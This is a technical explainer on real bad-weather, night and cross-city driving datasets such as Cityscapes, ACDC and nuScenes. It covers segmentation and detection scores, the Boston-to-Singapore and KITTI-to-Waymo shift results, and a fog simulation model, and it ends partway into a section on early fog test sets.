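# Real bad-weather, night and cross-city driving datasets, and how they compare with simulated weather

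## What the models do, how they are scored and what a shift is

Bad-weather, night and cross-city driving datasets are collections of images and other sensor recordings from real roads. Researchers use them to test the perception software of self-driving cars in conditions that differ from its training data. Perception software turns sensor readings into a description of the scene, such as where the road runs, which pixels belong to a pedestrian and how far away the next car is. It consists mostly of neural networks that learn from examples labelled by people, and most of those examples come from clear days in a few cities. A network that does very well on new images of that kind can still do badly on a wet street at night or a dry street in another country.

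### Tasks and sensors

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel of an image, or every point of a laser scan, a class such as road, person or sky. It does not separate objects of the same class, so five parked cars in a row come out as one patch of car. Object detection locates each object separately, so the objects can be counted. A 2D detector draws a rectangle around each object in the image and attaches a class and a confidence value. A 3D detector places a box in real space, with a position in metres, a length, width and height, and a heading.

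Panoptic segmentation combines the two tasks. Kirillov, He and colleagues (2018) defined it in *Panoptic Segmentation* as giving each pixel a class and an instance number, so the five parked cars are labelled as separate objects. The instance number matters only for countable things like cars and people. Road and sky, known as "stuff", have no instances to separate.

The data come from cameras, lidar and radar. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), which presents a driving dataset from Boston and Singapore, compares these sensors. Cameras record the edges, colour and light needed to tell a cyclist from a post, but distance is hard to recover from an image. Lidar measures distance accurately by sweeping laser beams around the car, but its points are sparse and typically reach only 50 to 150 metres. Radar reaches 200 to 300 metres and measures speed directly through the Doppler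 effect, but it produces even fewer points than lidar and locates them less precisely.

### Cityscapes

Many segmentation tests on bad-weather images start from the Cityscapes training set. For *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) filmed streets in 50 cities, mostly German, over spring, summer and autumn. They picked 5,000 frames from 27 of the cities for fine labelling, in which an annotator outlines everything in view, taking more than an hour and a half per image. Another 20,000 frames, from the other 23 cities, have rough outlines that took under seven minutes each. They split the fine set by city into 2,975 images for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing, and keep the test labels private.

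The annotators used 30 classes, of which 19 count towards the score. Eight of the 19 cover traffic: cars, trucks, buses, trains, motorcycles, bicycles, riders and pedestrians. The other eleven cover the surroundings: sky, vegetation, open terrain, road, sidewalk, buildings, fences, walls, poles, traffic signs and traffic lights. Most of the unscored classes are left out because they are too rare.

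Cordts and colleagues deliberately left heavy rain and snow out of Cityscapes because they thought such conditions needed specialized methods and their own datasets. The Cityscapes *dataset overview* lists daytime and good or medium weather among the dataset's features.

### Scores

The usual score for segmentation is intersection over union, or IoU. For one class, take the pixels that the model rightly gave to that class (true positives, TP), those it wrongly gave to it (false positives, FP) and those it missed (false negatives, FN):

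$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

Cityscapes adds up these counts over the whole test set and ignores pixels that the annotators left unclear. The mean over classes is the mIoU, and every class has the same weight in it however few pixels it has. An invented test set of 1,000 pixels shows the effect:

| True class | Pixels | Labelled road | Labelled car | Labelled person | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
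| Road | 700 | 690 | 10 | 0 | 690/720 = 95.8% |
| Car | 280 | 10 | 270 | 0 | 270/295 = 91.5% |
| Person | 20 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5/20 = 25.0% |

The model labels 96.5% of the pixels correctly, but its mIoU is only 70.8%. If it then mislabels the last five correct person pixels as road, pixel accuracy drops only to 96.0%, while mIoU drops to 62.2%. This makes mIoU a sensible score for driving, where the pedestrian matters most.

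Cordts and colleagues showed the same thing on real data with a control that ignored the test image and gave each pixel position the class most common there in training. It scored 80% IoU on road, zero on 13 of the 19 classes, and about 10% mIoU. Averaging also hides which classes got worse. With 19 classes, a five-point fall in mIoU can mean that every class lost five points or that a single class fell from 95 to zero.

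Detection needs a different score, because a detector produces a list of boxes with confidence values. Scoring starts with the most confident box and adds the rest in order of confidence. At each step, precision is the share of boxes so far that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. Recall never falls as boxes are added, while precision tends to fall as the boxes become less confident. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is the mean AP over classes.

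mAP depends on what counts as a match and which objects are scored, so an mAP from one dataset is not comparable with an mAP from another. For its separate task of outlining individual objects, Cityscapes uses the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, at ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. nuScenes uses the distance between box centres on the ground, at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, and averages over those thresholds and its ten classes. Caesar and colleagues chose distance because a pedestrian takes up so little ground that a slightly misplaced box may not overlap the true one at all. According to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), this rule separates finding an object from estimating its exact extent, which sparse lidar often cannot support. The nuScenes score also leaves out objects that returned no lidar or radar point, so a model is not penalised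 for missing them.

Panoptic quality (PQ), the score that Kirillov and colleagues introduced, mixes the two ideas. A predicted segment matches a true one only if their IoU is above 0.5, which makes double matches impossible. For each class,

$$PQ = \frac{\sum_{\text{matches}} \text{IoU}}{TP + \tfrac{1}{2}FP + \tfrac{1}{2}FN}$$

where TP, FP and FN now count segments and not pixels.

### Three causes of a drop

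A shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is then used on. In driving, shifts have three main causes, which tend to occur together. Weather and light change how things look. A different city changes which objects are in the scene, how many there are, how big they are and which side of the road traffic drives on. A different recording car usually means a different sensor, such as a camera with another resolution or a lidar with half as many beams.

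Researchers who work with simulators make the same distinction between appearance and content. *Self-Supervised Real-to-Sim Scene Generation* (2020) counts texture, colour, lighting and reflectance as appearance, and the number, class, placement, pose and scale of objects as content. *Bridging the Sim2Real gap with CARE* (2023) also counts class frequencies as content. *Domain generalization of 3D semantic segmentation in autonomous driving* (Sanchez, Deschaud and Goulette, 2022) adds the sensor, though it counts car sizes as appearance. The division is a little arbitrary, but for questions about cities, car size fits better under content because it varies with the country and not with the weather.

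Differences in appearance can affect scores even within a fair-weather dataset. Cordts and colleagues found that one network scored 3.8 points higher on Cityscapes images from the end of the recording year than on the whole test set. They suspected that the softer light of cloudy autumn days was the reason, and checked by sorting the images by outside temperature. The network scored 4.5 points higher on images from cold days and 0.9 points lower on images from warm days.

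A single before-and-after comparison cannot separate these causes. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a lidar-based car detector on KITTI, recorded on clear days around Karlsruhe, and tested it on Waymo's recordings from three places in the western United States. It reached 11.9 AP on near, unobstructed cars, while the same detector trained on Waymo data reached 85.3. The two datasets differ in weather, time of day, lidar, roads and traffic, and any of these could have lowered the score.

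The actual cause turned out to be rather mundane. Wang and colleagues took every car that the German-trained detector had at least roughly located and gave its box the true size, leaving position and heading alone. The score went from 11.9 to 77.1. The detector had been finding American cars all along and drawing German-sized boxes around them. (This is a diagnosis and not a remedy, since it uses the right answers.)

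Sanchez and colleagues instead changed one thing at a time. They deleted every second beam from SemanticKITTI, a labelled lidar dataset, so the scan was sparser but the streets, cars and weather were the same. Five of their six segmentation networks lost between 4.6 and 7.6 points of mIoU. The sixth, CENet, which flattens the scan into an image before processing it, lost 19.7. They also used PandaSet, where two different lidars recorded the same scenes. One of the more robust networks scored 44.2 with the spinning lidar and 22.2 with the forward-facing one.

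The effects of these shifts also don't simply add up. Sanchez and colleagues tested the six networks on the thinned-out scans and on a Chinese campus dataset with a similar lidar, which together cover the same kinds of shift that occur all at once in nuScenes. They still could not predict from those two sets of rankings how the networks would rank on nuScenes.

### Source-only models, oracles and what lies between

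A source-only model is trained on the original data and tested on the new data without any adjustment. An oracle is trained with labels from the new data, and its score shows roughly what is achievable there. Comparing the two on the same test set is more useful than comparing one model's scores on two test sets, which mixes the effect of the shift with differences in test difficulty.

Comparing a detector's scores on its own dataset and a new one can be badly misleading if one dataset is easier. One of Wang and colleagues' detectors, trained on nuScenes, scored 40.7 AP there and 71.4 on Lyft's recordings from Palo Alto (both for boxes seen from above). Lyft is the easier test, probably because its lidar is denser, so the score rose by 31 points despite the new city and new lidar. The oracle trained on Lyft scored 83.7, which left the detector 12 points short of what was possible.

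For weather, ACDC, a 2021 dataset of fog, night, rain and snow with the same 19 classes as Cityscapes, gives a good worked case. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, report three scores for the segmentation network HRNet:

| HRNet trained on | Tested on | mIoU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cityscapes | Cityscapes | 80.4 |
| Cityscapes (source-only) | ACDC | 35.3 |
| ACDC (oracle) | ACDC | 75.0 |

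The plain drop is 45.1 points. Training with labels from the new conditions brings the network back to within 5.4 points of its Cityscapes score, so most of the information was still in the images and the network had not learned to use it. An oracle's score is a reference point rather than an upper limit, because it depends on the number of labelled training images, and ACDC has 1,600 against 2,975 for Cityscapes. Weather also does not explain all of the 39.7 points between the source-only model and the oracle. ACDC was recorded in Switzerland with a different camera, so some of the gap comes from scene content and the sensor, but we cannot tell how much from these three scores.

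Methods for closing the gap differ in which data they may use. Unsupervised domain adaptation uses unlabelled data from the new conditions, which is far cheaper than labelled data. Sakaridis and colleagues tried eight such methods on an older network with a source-only score of 38.0 and an oracle score of 55.3. The best method scored 45.7, closing 7.7 points of the 17.3-point gap. That share, about 45%, is more informative than the 7.7 points alone, although any weakness in the oracle also affects it.

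Domain generalization uses no data from the new conditions. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (Schwonberg and Gottschalk, 2025) describes a change of approach. Older methods tried to learn robust features from the source data, for instance by randomizing colours and styles. Newer ones start from a vision foundation model, a large image model pretrained on broad data, and try to preserve what it has already learned. The "no data" rule has become somewhat blurry. The survey covers models trained on synthetic street scenes, and Schwonberg and Gottschalk object that many methods use real photographs to vary the style, which makes comparisons less fair. Pretraining also makes the rule harder to apply, because a huge crawl of web images very probably includes fog and night scenes, even if the later training data doesn't.

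### Real captures and simulated corruptions

Test data for bad conditions can be recorded on the road or simulated. Real recordings include all the weather's effects on the scene and the sensor, even those nobody would have thought to program. But they are slow to label. Each ACDC image took 3.3 hours on average, about twice the Cityscapes figure, which makes some 13,000 hours for all 4,006. ACDC's pairing with clear-weather images is also only approximate. Sakaridis and colleagues drove each route a second time in good conditions and matched frames by GPS, so the viewpoint differs slightly and the traffic is different.

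A simulated corruption adds computed fog, snow or noise to a clear image or scan. The original labels still apply, so extra data take very little work to produce, and the clear and degraded versions match pixel for pixel. The experimenter can also set the severity, usually from 1 to 5. The city and camera stay the same, so any loss in score comes from the corruption alone. But the computed fog may not resemble real fog. A network might lose 20 points on simulated fog and 5, or 40, on a real foggy road.

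Full simulators render the whole street, which helps with events too rare or too expensive to film. But the rendered street then differs from a real one, in addition to any difference between simulated and real weather. *CARLA2Real* (2024), which concerns the driving simulator CARLA, describes a substantial remaining difference in how rendered and real images look, besides the differences in which objects appear and where. Applying a simulated corruption to a real photograph avoids most of these problems because the street is real.

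## Models tested in another city, 2017 to 2026

Streets differ from city to city even in clear weather, a change that adding fog to a photograph doesn't reproduce. In an early test of how this affects segmentation, *No More Discrimination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2017) took a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes and tested it in Rome, Rio de Janeiro, Tokyo and Taipei.

### Four cities from Street View

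Chen and colleagues used images from Google Street View instead of driving to collect their own. They chose 1,600 random locations in each city and downloaded two images of each, taken at different times. For testing, 15 image-processing experts labelled 100 images per city with 13 of the 19 Cityscapes classes. The six missing classes are walls, fences, poles, open terrain, trucks and trains.

The network scored 64.6 mIoU on Cityscapes images from Frankfurt and 35.1 to 39.2 in the new cities. To get an oracle score for a city, Chen and colleagues trained the network further on 90 of the city's labelled images and tested it on the other ten. They did this ten times, with ten different test images each time, and averaged the results.

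| City | Source-only mIoU | After adaptation | Oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rome | 38.2 | 42.9 | 43.8 |
| Rio | 38.5 | 42.5 | 49.1 |
| Tokyo | 39.2 | 42.8 | 48.3 |
| Taipei | 35.1 | 39.6 | 46.4 |

Chen and colleagues thought they saw the loss grow with distance from Frankfurt. Their own numbers don't really show this: Rome is by far the nearest of the four cities, and Tokyo scored a point higher. Their other explanation is better. Taipei has many scooters on its roads and many shop signs on its buildings, and both are uncommon in Frankfurt. These are some of the class scores before any adaptation:

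| Class (IoU) | Rome | Rio | Tokyo | Taipei |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road | 77.7 | 69.0 | 81.2 | 77.2 |
| Building | 83.5 | 77.0 | 71.7 | 76.0 |
| Car | 67.2 | 61.2 | 57.6 | 54.9 |
| Person | 21.6 | 38.2 | 39.3 | 10.9 |
| Motorcycle | 6.1 | 11.5 | 1.6 | 15.3 |
| Bicycle | 0.6 | 3.4 | 33.8 | 5.2 |
| Traffic light | 0.1 | 4.7 | 8.7 | 5.9 |

Chen and colleagues give no class scores for Frankfurt, so the best available comparison is the oracle, which had 90 local images to learn from. With those images, the score for motorcycles, a class that includes scooters, rose from 15.3 to 47.8 in Taipei and from 6.1 to 38.3 in Rome. The scooters were therefore recognisable in the images, and the network had probably seen too few of them in Germany.

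Even the oracle, which was trained on local streets, never scored above 13.9 on traffic lights, so the change of city can't be the only problem. The lights may be too small in images of 1280 by 647 pixels.

We also can't tell from this experiment how much of the overall drop the cities themselves caused. The network's score fell by an average of 27 points between Frankfurt and the new cities, and training the oracle on local labels recovered only nine of them. Street View's cameras or differences in labelling may explain some of the other 18. But 90 images is very little training data, and the oracle is erratic on rare classes. It scored 10.6 on buses in Rome, where the source-only network scored 30.4.

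Chen and colleagues used the unlabelled images to adapt the segmentation network to the new city. They added a discriminator, a small network that predicts from the segmentation network's internal features whether those features come from Cityscapes or the new city. They trained the segmentation network against it, which made the features from the two sources more alike. This gained 2.6 points on average, and separate discriminators for each class added another 0.9. Training these requires a class label for each patch of the image. The new city has no labels, so they used the segmentation network's predictions instead.

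The last step uses the two images downloaded for each place, which were taken at different times. Anything that matches in both has probably not moved, so it is unlikely to be a car or a person. The method finds these matching regions and rules out the movable classes there. This step raised the score by a little over half a point.

In total, adaptation gained between 3.6 and 4.7 points, closing about 46% of the average gap to the oracle. The best adaptation method closed a similar share, 45%, on ACDC's bad-weather images. But in Tokyo the score for sky fell from 75.7 to 64.3, while nearly every other class improved.

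### More places, then the same car in two of them

Several datasets soon covered more of the world. Caesar and colleagues list Mapillary Vistas, with 25,000 images from around the globe and 152 classes, and BDD100K, with 100,000 clips totaling about 1,000 hours from New York and San Francisco. Both include night and rain. The India Driving Dataset added Indian roads. Researchers still test Cityscapes models on BDD100K, but the streets, cameras and weather all change at once.

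nuScenes is more useful for separating these, because Caesar and colleagues recorded both of its cities with the same equipment. They drove two Renault Zoe electric cars with identical sensor layouts. *nuScenes Revisited* (2025) gives the lidar as a Velodyne HDL32E and the cameras as six Basler units. A model that does worse in Singapore than in Boston therefore can't blame the hardware.

The six cameras cover 360 degrees around the car, each taking 12 images a second at 1600 by 900 pixels. The lidar has 32 beams, turns 20 times a second and reaches up to 70 metres. Five radars reach up to 250 metres. Each camera fires when the lidar sweeps past the centre of its view, so the image and the laser points show the same instant.

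To build nuScenes, Caesar and colleagues hand-picked 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from 15 hours of driving, which covered 242 km at an average of 16 km/h. They looked for busy intersections, construction sites, ambulances, animals, jaywalkers and difficult manoeuvres. nuScenes is therefore harder than an ordinary drive, and how often something appears in it doesn't show how common it is in Boston or Singapore.

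Annotators labelled about 40,000 keyframes, two for each second of recording. In each keyframe, they drew a 3D box around every object from 23 classes that had returned at least one lidar or radar point. An average keyframe has 20 vehicles and 7 pedestrians. The most common class has about 10,000 times as many boxes as the rarest. For the detection task, Caesar and colleagues merged similar classes and dropped the rarest ones, which left ten. The official split has 700 scenes for training, 150 for validation and 150 for testing, and the test labels are private.

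Boston supplies 55% of the keyframes, from Seaport and South Boston. The rest come from three districts of Singapore: One-North (21.5%), Queenstown (13.5%) and Holland Village (10%). Traffic drives on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore. Caesar and colleagues also mention differences in vegetation, buildings, vehicles and road markings.

### Where it is dark in nuScenes

A comparison of Boston with Singapore measures the effect of the city only if the weather and light are similar in both sets of recordings. Caesar and colleagues report that 19.4% of all keyframes are rainy and 11.6% were recorded at night, but they don't break down either figure by city. The rain label covers any scene with raindrops on the windscreen, whether or not it was still raining.

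Later papers that use the dataset give more exact counts. *DualCross* (2023), which adapts camera models that reconstruct the scene as seen from above, counts 467 Boston scenes and 383 Singapore scenes among the 850 with public labels, including 99 night scenes and 165 rain scenes. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) gives the same night and rain totals, and adds that the dataset's first archive contains no scenes of either kind. That archive has 85 scenes, 59 of them from One-North, so trying out a model on it alone covers only dry daytime driving.

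The data split in *PreSight* (2024) implies that the night scenes are spread very unevenly across districts. *PreSight* is a method that helps a car's perception with a 3D model built from earlier drives through the same place. It needed a split by district, with Boston and Queenstown for training and One-North and Holland Village for testing. That would have left too few night scenes for training, so *PreSight* moved 32 night scenes from Holland Village into the training set. The final split has 65 night scenes for training and 34 for testing.

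All 34 test scenes are from Singapore, and so are the 32 from Holland Village. At least 66 of the 99 night scenes are therefore in Singapore, and the other 33 are in Boston or Queenstown. That makes at least 17% of the Singapore scenes night scenes, against at most 7% in Boston. A day-to-night test on nuScenes is partly a test of moving to Singapore, and a Boston-to-Singapore test is partly a test of driving at night. Neither Caesar and colleagues nor *DualCross* gives a count of rain by city, so rain results could have a similar problem. (Waymo's rainy recordings from Kirkland, near Seattle, also change the place and the weather together.)

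This affects how one reads a small table in the nuScenes paper. Caesar and colleagues took three detectors trained on both cities and compared their mAP on parts of the validation set with their mAP on all of it:

| Detector | Sensor | Singapore | Rain | Night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OFT | Camera | 6% lower | 10% lower | 55% lower |
| MonoDIS | Camera | 8% lower | 3% higher | 58% lower |
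| PointPillars | Lidar | 1% lower | 6% lower | 36% lower |

Since the detectors had trained on Singapore data, the first column measures how hard the Singapore scenes are, not the effect of moving to a new city. The small drops there may partly come from the night scenes. The 36% drop for lidar at night is odd, because a lidar emits its own light and darkness should hardly affect it. Caesar and colleagues point out that night scenes have very few objects, and that poorly visible objects are harder to annotate. Both would lower a detector's score without any fault in the sensor. The validation set also has only 602 night keyframes, or about 15 scenes at 40 keyframes per scene.

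### From Boston to Singapore

*xMUDA* (Jaritz, Vu and colleagues, 2019) turned nuScenes into two adaptation tests that later work has adopted, one from Boston to Singapore and the other from day to night. The task is semantic segmentation of lidar points, which a camera network and a lidar network perform separately. Both tests use only the front camera and the lidar points within its view.

nuScenes had only boxes at the time, so Jaritz and colleagues had to make the point labels themselves. A point inside a box took the class of that box, and every other point became background. They then sorted the scenes by city or by time of day using the metadata. The official validation set became the test set, and they divided the official training set into training and validation parts.

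| Split | Source training frames | Target training frames | Target validation frames | Target test frames |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boston to Singapore | 15,695 | 9,665 | 2,770 | 2,929 |
| Day to night | 24,745 | 2,779 | 606 | 602 |

Some classes had almost no objects in the few night frames, so Jaritz and colleagues merged the ten detection classes into five. Cars, trucks, buses, trailers and construction vehicles became "vehicle", motorcycles and bicycles became "bike", and cones and barriers became "traffic boundary". Pedestrians and background stayed as they were. The merging makes the scores more stable but hides some differences between cities, because a network that labels Singapore's trucks as buses is not penalised.

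*DualCross* later split the same scenes differently, with 96 Singapore scenes and 25 night scenes for validation. It added a dry-to-rain test with 41 rain scenes for validation. Its task is also different, so its scores are not comparable with those of Jaritz and colleagues.

The adaptation method in *xMUDA* relies on the two sensors failing in different ways. At night the camera network may miss a parked car that the lidar network still finds. Each network therefore gets a second output, whose only job is to predict what the other network will say. For $N$ points and $C$ classes, training reduces the divergence

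$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C} P_{n,c}\,\log\frac{P_{n,c}}{Q_{n,c}}$$

where $P$ is one network's main prediction and $Q$ is the other network's attempt to imitate it. This needs no labels, so it also works on the Singapore data. The imitation has its own output because otherwise the two networks could agree by throwing away whatever only one sensor can see. A second round of training adds pseudo-labels, which are the adapted network's own confident predictions on the new data.

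| Test | Network | Source-only mIoU | Adapted, with pseudo-labels | Oracle | Share of gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boston to Singapore | Camera | 53.4 | 61.1 | 66.4 | 59% |
| Boston to Singapore | Lidar | 46.5 | 54.1 | 63.8 | 44% |
| Boston to Singapore | Average of both | 61.3 | 63.2 | 71.6 | 18% |
| Day to night | Camera | 42.2 | 47.1 | 48.6 | 77% |
| Day to night | Lidar | 41.2 | 46.7 | 47.1 | 93% |
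| Day to night | Average of both | 47.8 | 50.8 | 55.2 | 41% |

The lidar gap between Boston and Singapore probably isolates the effect of changing city better than any other result here. Both cities use the same lidar model, and darkness should affect it little, yet the source-only network is 17.3 points behind the oracle. The camera network is only 13.0 points behind, even though it also has to handle the extra night scenes. Changes in shape therefore seem to matter more than changes in appearance. Jaritz and colleagues give the example of Singapore's delivery motorcycles with a storage box on the back. Their shape can resemble a vehicle in the lidar data, but the camera image helps to tell them apart. An uneven spread of rain could still account for part of the lidar gap.

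By these gaps, moving to Singapore is worse than moving from day to night. Absolute scores are much lower at night, but so are the oracle's. Training on night labels raises the camera network's score only from 42.2 to 48.6. Night scenes may be hard in ways that training doesn't fix, or the oracle may have had too little to learn from, with 2,779 night frames against 9,665 from Singapore. I would not put much weight on the exact ranking, because the night test uses only about 15 scenes.

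Averaging the predictions of the two source-only networks gives 61.3 in Singapore, slightly more than the adapted camera network reaches alone. Adding a second sensor thus helps about as much as adapting the camera network, and it leaves less for adaptation to add. Some older adaptation methods made the average worse. For example, Deep logCORAL, which aligns feature statistics between the two cities, lowered it to 59.1. Adapted results are better when a single network combines the features of both sensors before making a prediction. Adaptation with pseudo-labels raised that network's score from 59.9 to 66.6, against 72.2 for the oracle.

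Jaritz and colleagues chose which saved version of each network to test by its score on the validation set, which has labels from the target. The results are therefore not quite unsupervised, since someone with no labels from Singapore could not have made that choice.

A third test in *xMUDA*, from A2D2 to SemanticKITTI, also changes the sensor. Both datasets were recorded in Germany, but A2D2 has three lidars with 16 beams each, and SemanticKITTI has one with 64. The lidar network trained on A2D2 scored 36.6, and the oracle 71.0. The 34.4-point gap is twice the one between Boston and Singapore. The comparison is rough because this test has ten classes instead of five, but changing the lidar within one country can evidently reduce accuracy more than moving to another continent with the same lidar.

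Fei, Huang and colleagues (2022) used the same kind of country-to-country test in *UniDA3D* to study which frames are worth training on. Consecutive frames of one drive look nearly alike, so much of the Singapore data is repetitive, and some Boston frames resemble Singapore much more than others do. Their method trains a discriminator to tell Boston frames from Singapore frames, then uses its output to pick the Boston frames that look most like Singapore and the most informative Singapore frames. They report that this selection gives gains of 7.75% over *xMUDA* and 4.61% over DsCML, a later method.

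### The other side of the road

Oncoming traffic and parked cars switch sides between Boston and Singapore. Neither Caesar and colleagues nor Jaritz and colleagues measured the effect of this change alone. It may be smaller than expected, because mirroring training images left to right is a routine way to add variety. Jaritz and colleagues did this, and a mirrored Boston street has left-hand traffic. The mirrored images still don't fully resemble Singapore, since the lettering on signs is backwards and the buildings, trees and vehicles are those of Boston.

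Mirroring can also remove the difference in driving side from a comparison between cities. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) does this for software that steers the car, rather than for perception. It uses nuPlan, a dataset of recorded traffic from several cities, and mirrors the Singapore scenarios so that traffic drives on the right. After flipping each scenario, it changes the orientation of the road edges but keeps that of the lanes. This is easy when a scenario consists of rectangles and lines on a map, but mirrored photographs would still contain backward lettering.

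### Car size and how to correct for it

The German-trained lidar detector of Wang and colleagues drew German-sized boxes around American cars. Lidar only reaches the side of a car that faces it, so the detector has to use the cars it trained on to estimate where the far side is. The best-selling vehicle in the United States at the time was a Ford pickup about 5 metres long, and in Germany it was the 4-metre Volkswagen Golf.

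Wang and colleagues count a car as found only if the predicted and true boxes overlap with an IoU above 0.7. In 3D, this is very strict about size. If a detector predicts a box of 4.0 by 1.7 by 1.5 metres for a vehicle that measures 5.0 by 2.0 by 1.8 metres, the car counts as missed even when the predicted box lies entirely inside the true one, because the IoU is only 10.2/18.0, or 0.57. When Wang and colleagues lowered the threshold on KITTI, the scores rose immediately and levelled off below 0.4. There, detectors trained on the other datasets did about as well as the one trained on KITTI.

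The nuScenes score would hardly register this failure, since it matches boxes by the distance between their centres. The badly sized box above could count as a perfect match. Size only comes in through the nuScenes detection score (NDS), a combined score that Caesar and colleagues define as

$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\Big[5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{i=1}^{5}\big(1-\min(1, e_i)\big)\Big]$$

where the five errors $e_i$ concern position, size, heading, speed and attributes such as whether a person is sitting or standing. The size error is one minus the IoU after lining up the two boxes. For the example it is 0.43, and if every object had this error the detector would lose 4.3 points out of 100. Under the rule that Wang and colleagues use, it would lose nearly everything.

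Wang and colleagues proposed a practical remedy, called statistical normalization, that needs only the average car size in the new country. They add the difference between the two countries' average height, width and length to every labelled car box in the original training data, and stretch or shrink the lidar points inside each box to fit. They then train the detector a little longer on these altered scenes. The averages could come from a vehicle registry or sales figures, so the method needs no labelled scans from the new country, although in their main experiments Wang and colleagues took the averages from the target dataset's own labels.

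They also tried training on ten labelled scenes from the new place. These are the AP scores for near, unobstructed cars:

| Trained on → tested on | Unchanged | Statistical normalization | Ten labelled scenes | True sizes filled in | Oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KITTI → Waymo | 11.9 | 53.3 | 70.9 | 77.1 | 85.3 |
| KITTI → Argoverse | 27.7 | 48.2 | 49.2 | 65.7 | 57.8 |
| KITTI → nuScenes | 13.3 | 23.9 | 21.7 | 33.5 | 38.1 |
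| Waymo → KITTI | 13.1 | 48.7 | 67.0 | 78.2 | 82.5 |

Correcting the average size improves results in every row, in both directions between Germany and the United States. The results in the true-sizes column rely on the correct answers, which is how they can beat the oracle on Argoverse. Using ten labelled scenes works much better than the size correction in both Waymo rows and about as well in the other two.

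An even simpler fix is to leave the detector unchanged and add the average difference in car size to each box it predicts. This raised the score on Waymo only from 11.9 to 16.2, and lowered it on Argoverse from 27.7 to 9.0. Wang and colleagues explain that the detector already predicts somewhat larger boxes when it sees larger cars, so the full correction overshoots. The same Waymo boxes scored 86.1 when viewed from above, which ignores height, so nearly all the remaining error must be in the boxes' height or vertical position.

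The datasets also differ in their lidars, and Waymo has about ten times as many points per car as nuScenes. But filling in the true car sizes, which changes neither the lidar nor the position of the boxes, closes about 89% of the gap from KITTI to Waymo and 81% of the gap from KITTI to nuScenes. Car size therefore looks like the main cause for those pairs, though not for every pair. A detector trained on Lyft's Palo Alto recordings scored 39.4 on KITTI and only 58.4 with the true sizes, compared with the oracle's 82.5.

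### Streets the model has already seen

A test in a new city at least guarantees new streets, which the official nuScenes split does not. Caesar and colleagues gave the training, validation and test sets the same mix of countries, rain and night, so both cities appear in all three. The drives cover a few districts, and most of the data comes from intersections, which a car is likely to cross more than once. *PreSight* depends on such repeat visits, using 82 scenes from One-North and Holland Village to build its 3D models and 154 others from the same districts to test them.

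Testing a model on the same streets it trained on is a fairly mild problem for pedestrian detection, because different people will be there the next time. It is much worse for online map prediction, where a network uses current sensor data to draw the lane lines, kerbs and crossings around the car, because these features don't move. If the network trained on an intersection, it can recognise the place from the buildings and reproduce the map it memorised, without working out the road layout from the sensor data. It would then score well in validation and could fail in the next district.

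*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) treats this as data leakage, meaning that information from the test set has entered training. As the title suggests, such a test measures how well the network identifies its location. The paper cites a parallel from ecology, where large-scale mapping models predicted poorly when researchers validated them on separate areas. A geographic split prevents this leakage by putting each area entirely in either training or testing. Until a map model has passed a test on such a split, its nuScenes score applies only to streets in its training data.

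In nuScenes, lighting is correlated with location, so a geographic split can also change the lighting between training and test. *PreSight* avoided this by moving 32 night scenes from Holland Village, a test district, into training. This gave the network enough night data, but it also put some of the test district's streets in the training set.

A new split can also leak when the model being tested was trained on the original one. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* makes its own split of nuScenes but uses a driving planner trained on the official training set, which contains 192 of the paper's 228 test scenes. The paper points this out and does not claim to have tested the planner on new scenes.

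### Why simulated weather misses these failures

A weather corruption cannot reproduce a city shift because it keeps the original labels. Adding fog to a KITTI scan, at any severity, leaves the same German cars with the same labeled box sizes. The detector may miss some cars in the fog, but the fog should not cause the size errors that the detector made in the United States.

Simulated weather also doesn't change the traffic or road layout in a dataset. Adding simulated rain to Cityscapes doesn't change the number of scooters, and nuScenes-C, a version of nuScenes with simulated corruptions, still covers only the roads of Boston and Singapore. Road layout can differ a lot even between those two cities. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) counted situations involving a roundabout in about 120 hours of nuPlan driving from each city and found 508 in Singapore and 219 in Boston.

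The two kinds of failure can produce the same average score. Fog and a move to Taipei could each lower a network's score on motorcycles by 20 points, fog because it obscures them and the move because motorcycles there look different from those in the training images. Training on foggy German streets might fix the fog problem but would do little for the drop in Taipei.

Part of a city shift can be simulated, but only by editing the scene's content. Statistical normalization stretches German cars to American length, and mirroring puts Boston's traffic on the left. Unlike weather corruptions, both change the labels as well as the input.

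## The first real fog and night test sets, 2018 to 2020

Labeled images of foggy streets are harder to get than labeled images of another city, because fog is rare and annotators often can't see where a distant car ends. In *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017), Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool therefore added synthetic fog to clear Cityscapes images, which already had labels. They trained on these images and tested on a small set of real foggy ones. The same three researchers later recorded the ACDC dataset.

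### How to compute fog

The calculation uses a standard optical model for daytime fog. For each pixel,

$$I = J\cdot t + L\cdot(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

where $I$ is the foggy pixel, $J$ is the same pixel in clear air, $L$ is the colour of the fog and $d$ is the distance to the object in metres. The transmission $t$ is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, and light scattered by the fog makes up the rest. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how dense the fog is.

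With $\beta = 0.02$, about 37% ($e^{-1}$) of the light from an object 50 m away reaches the camera, and about 14% from an object 100 m away. The fog adds the same amount of light to everything at one distance, so the difference in brightness between two neighbouring objects is multiplied by $t$. A car that is 80 grey levels darker than the road in clear air is 29 levels darker at 50 m and 11 at 100 m.

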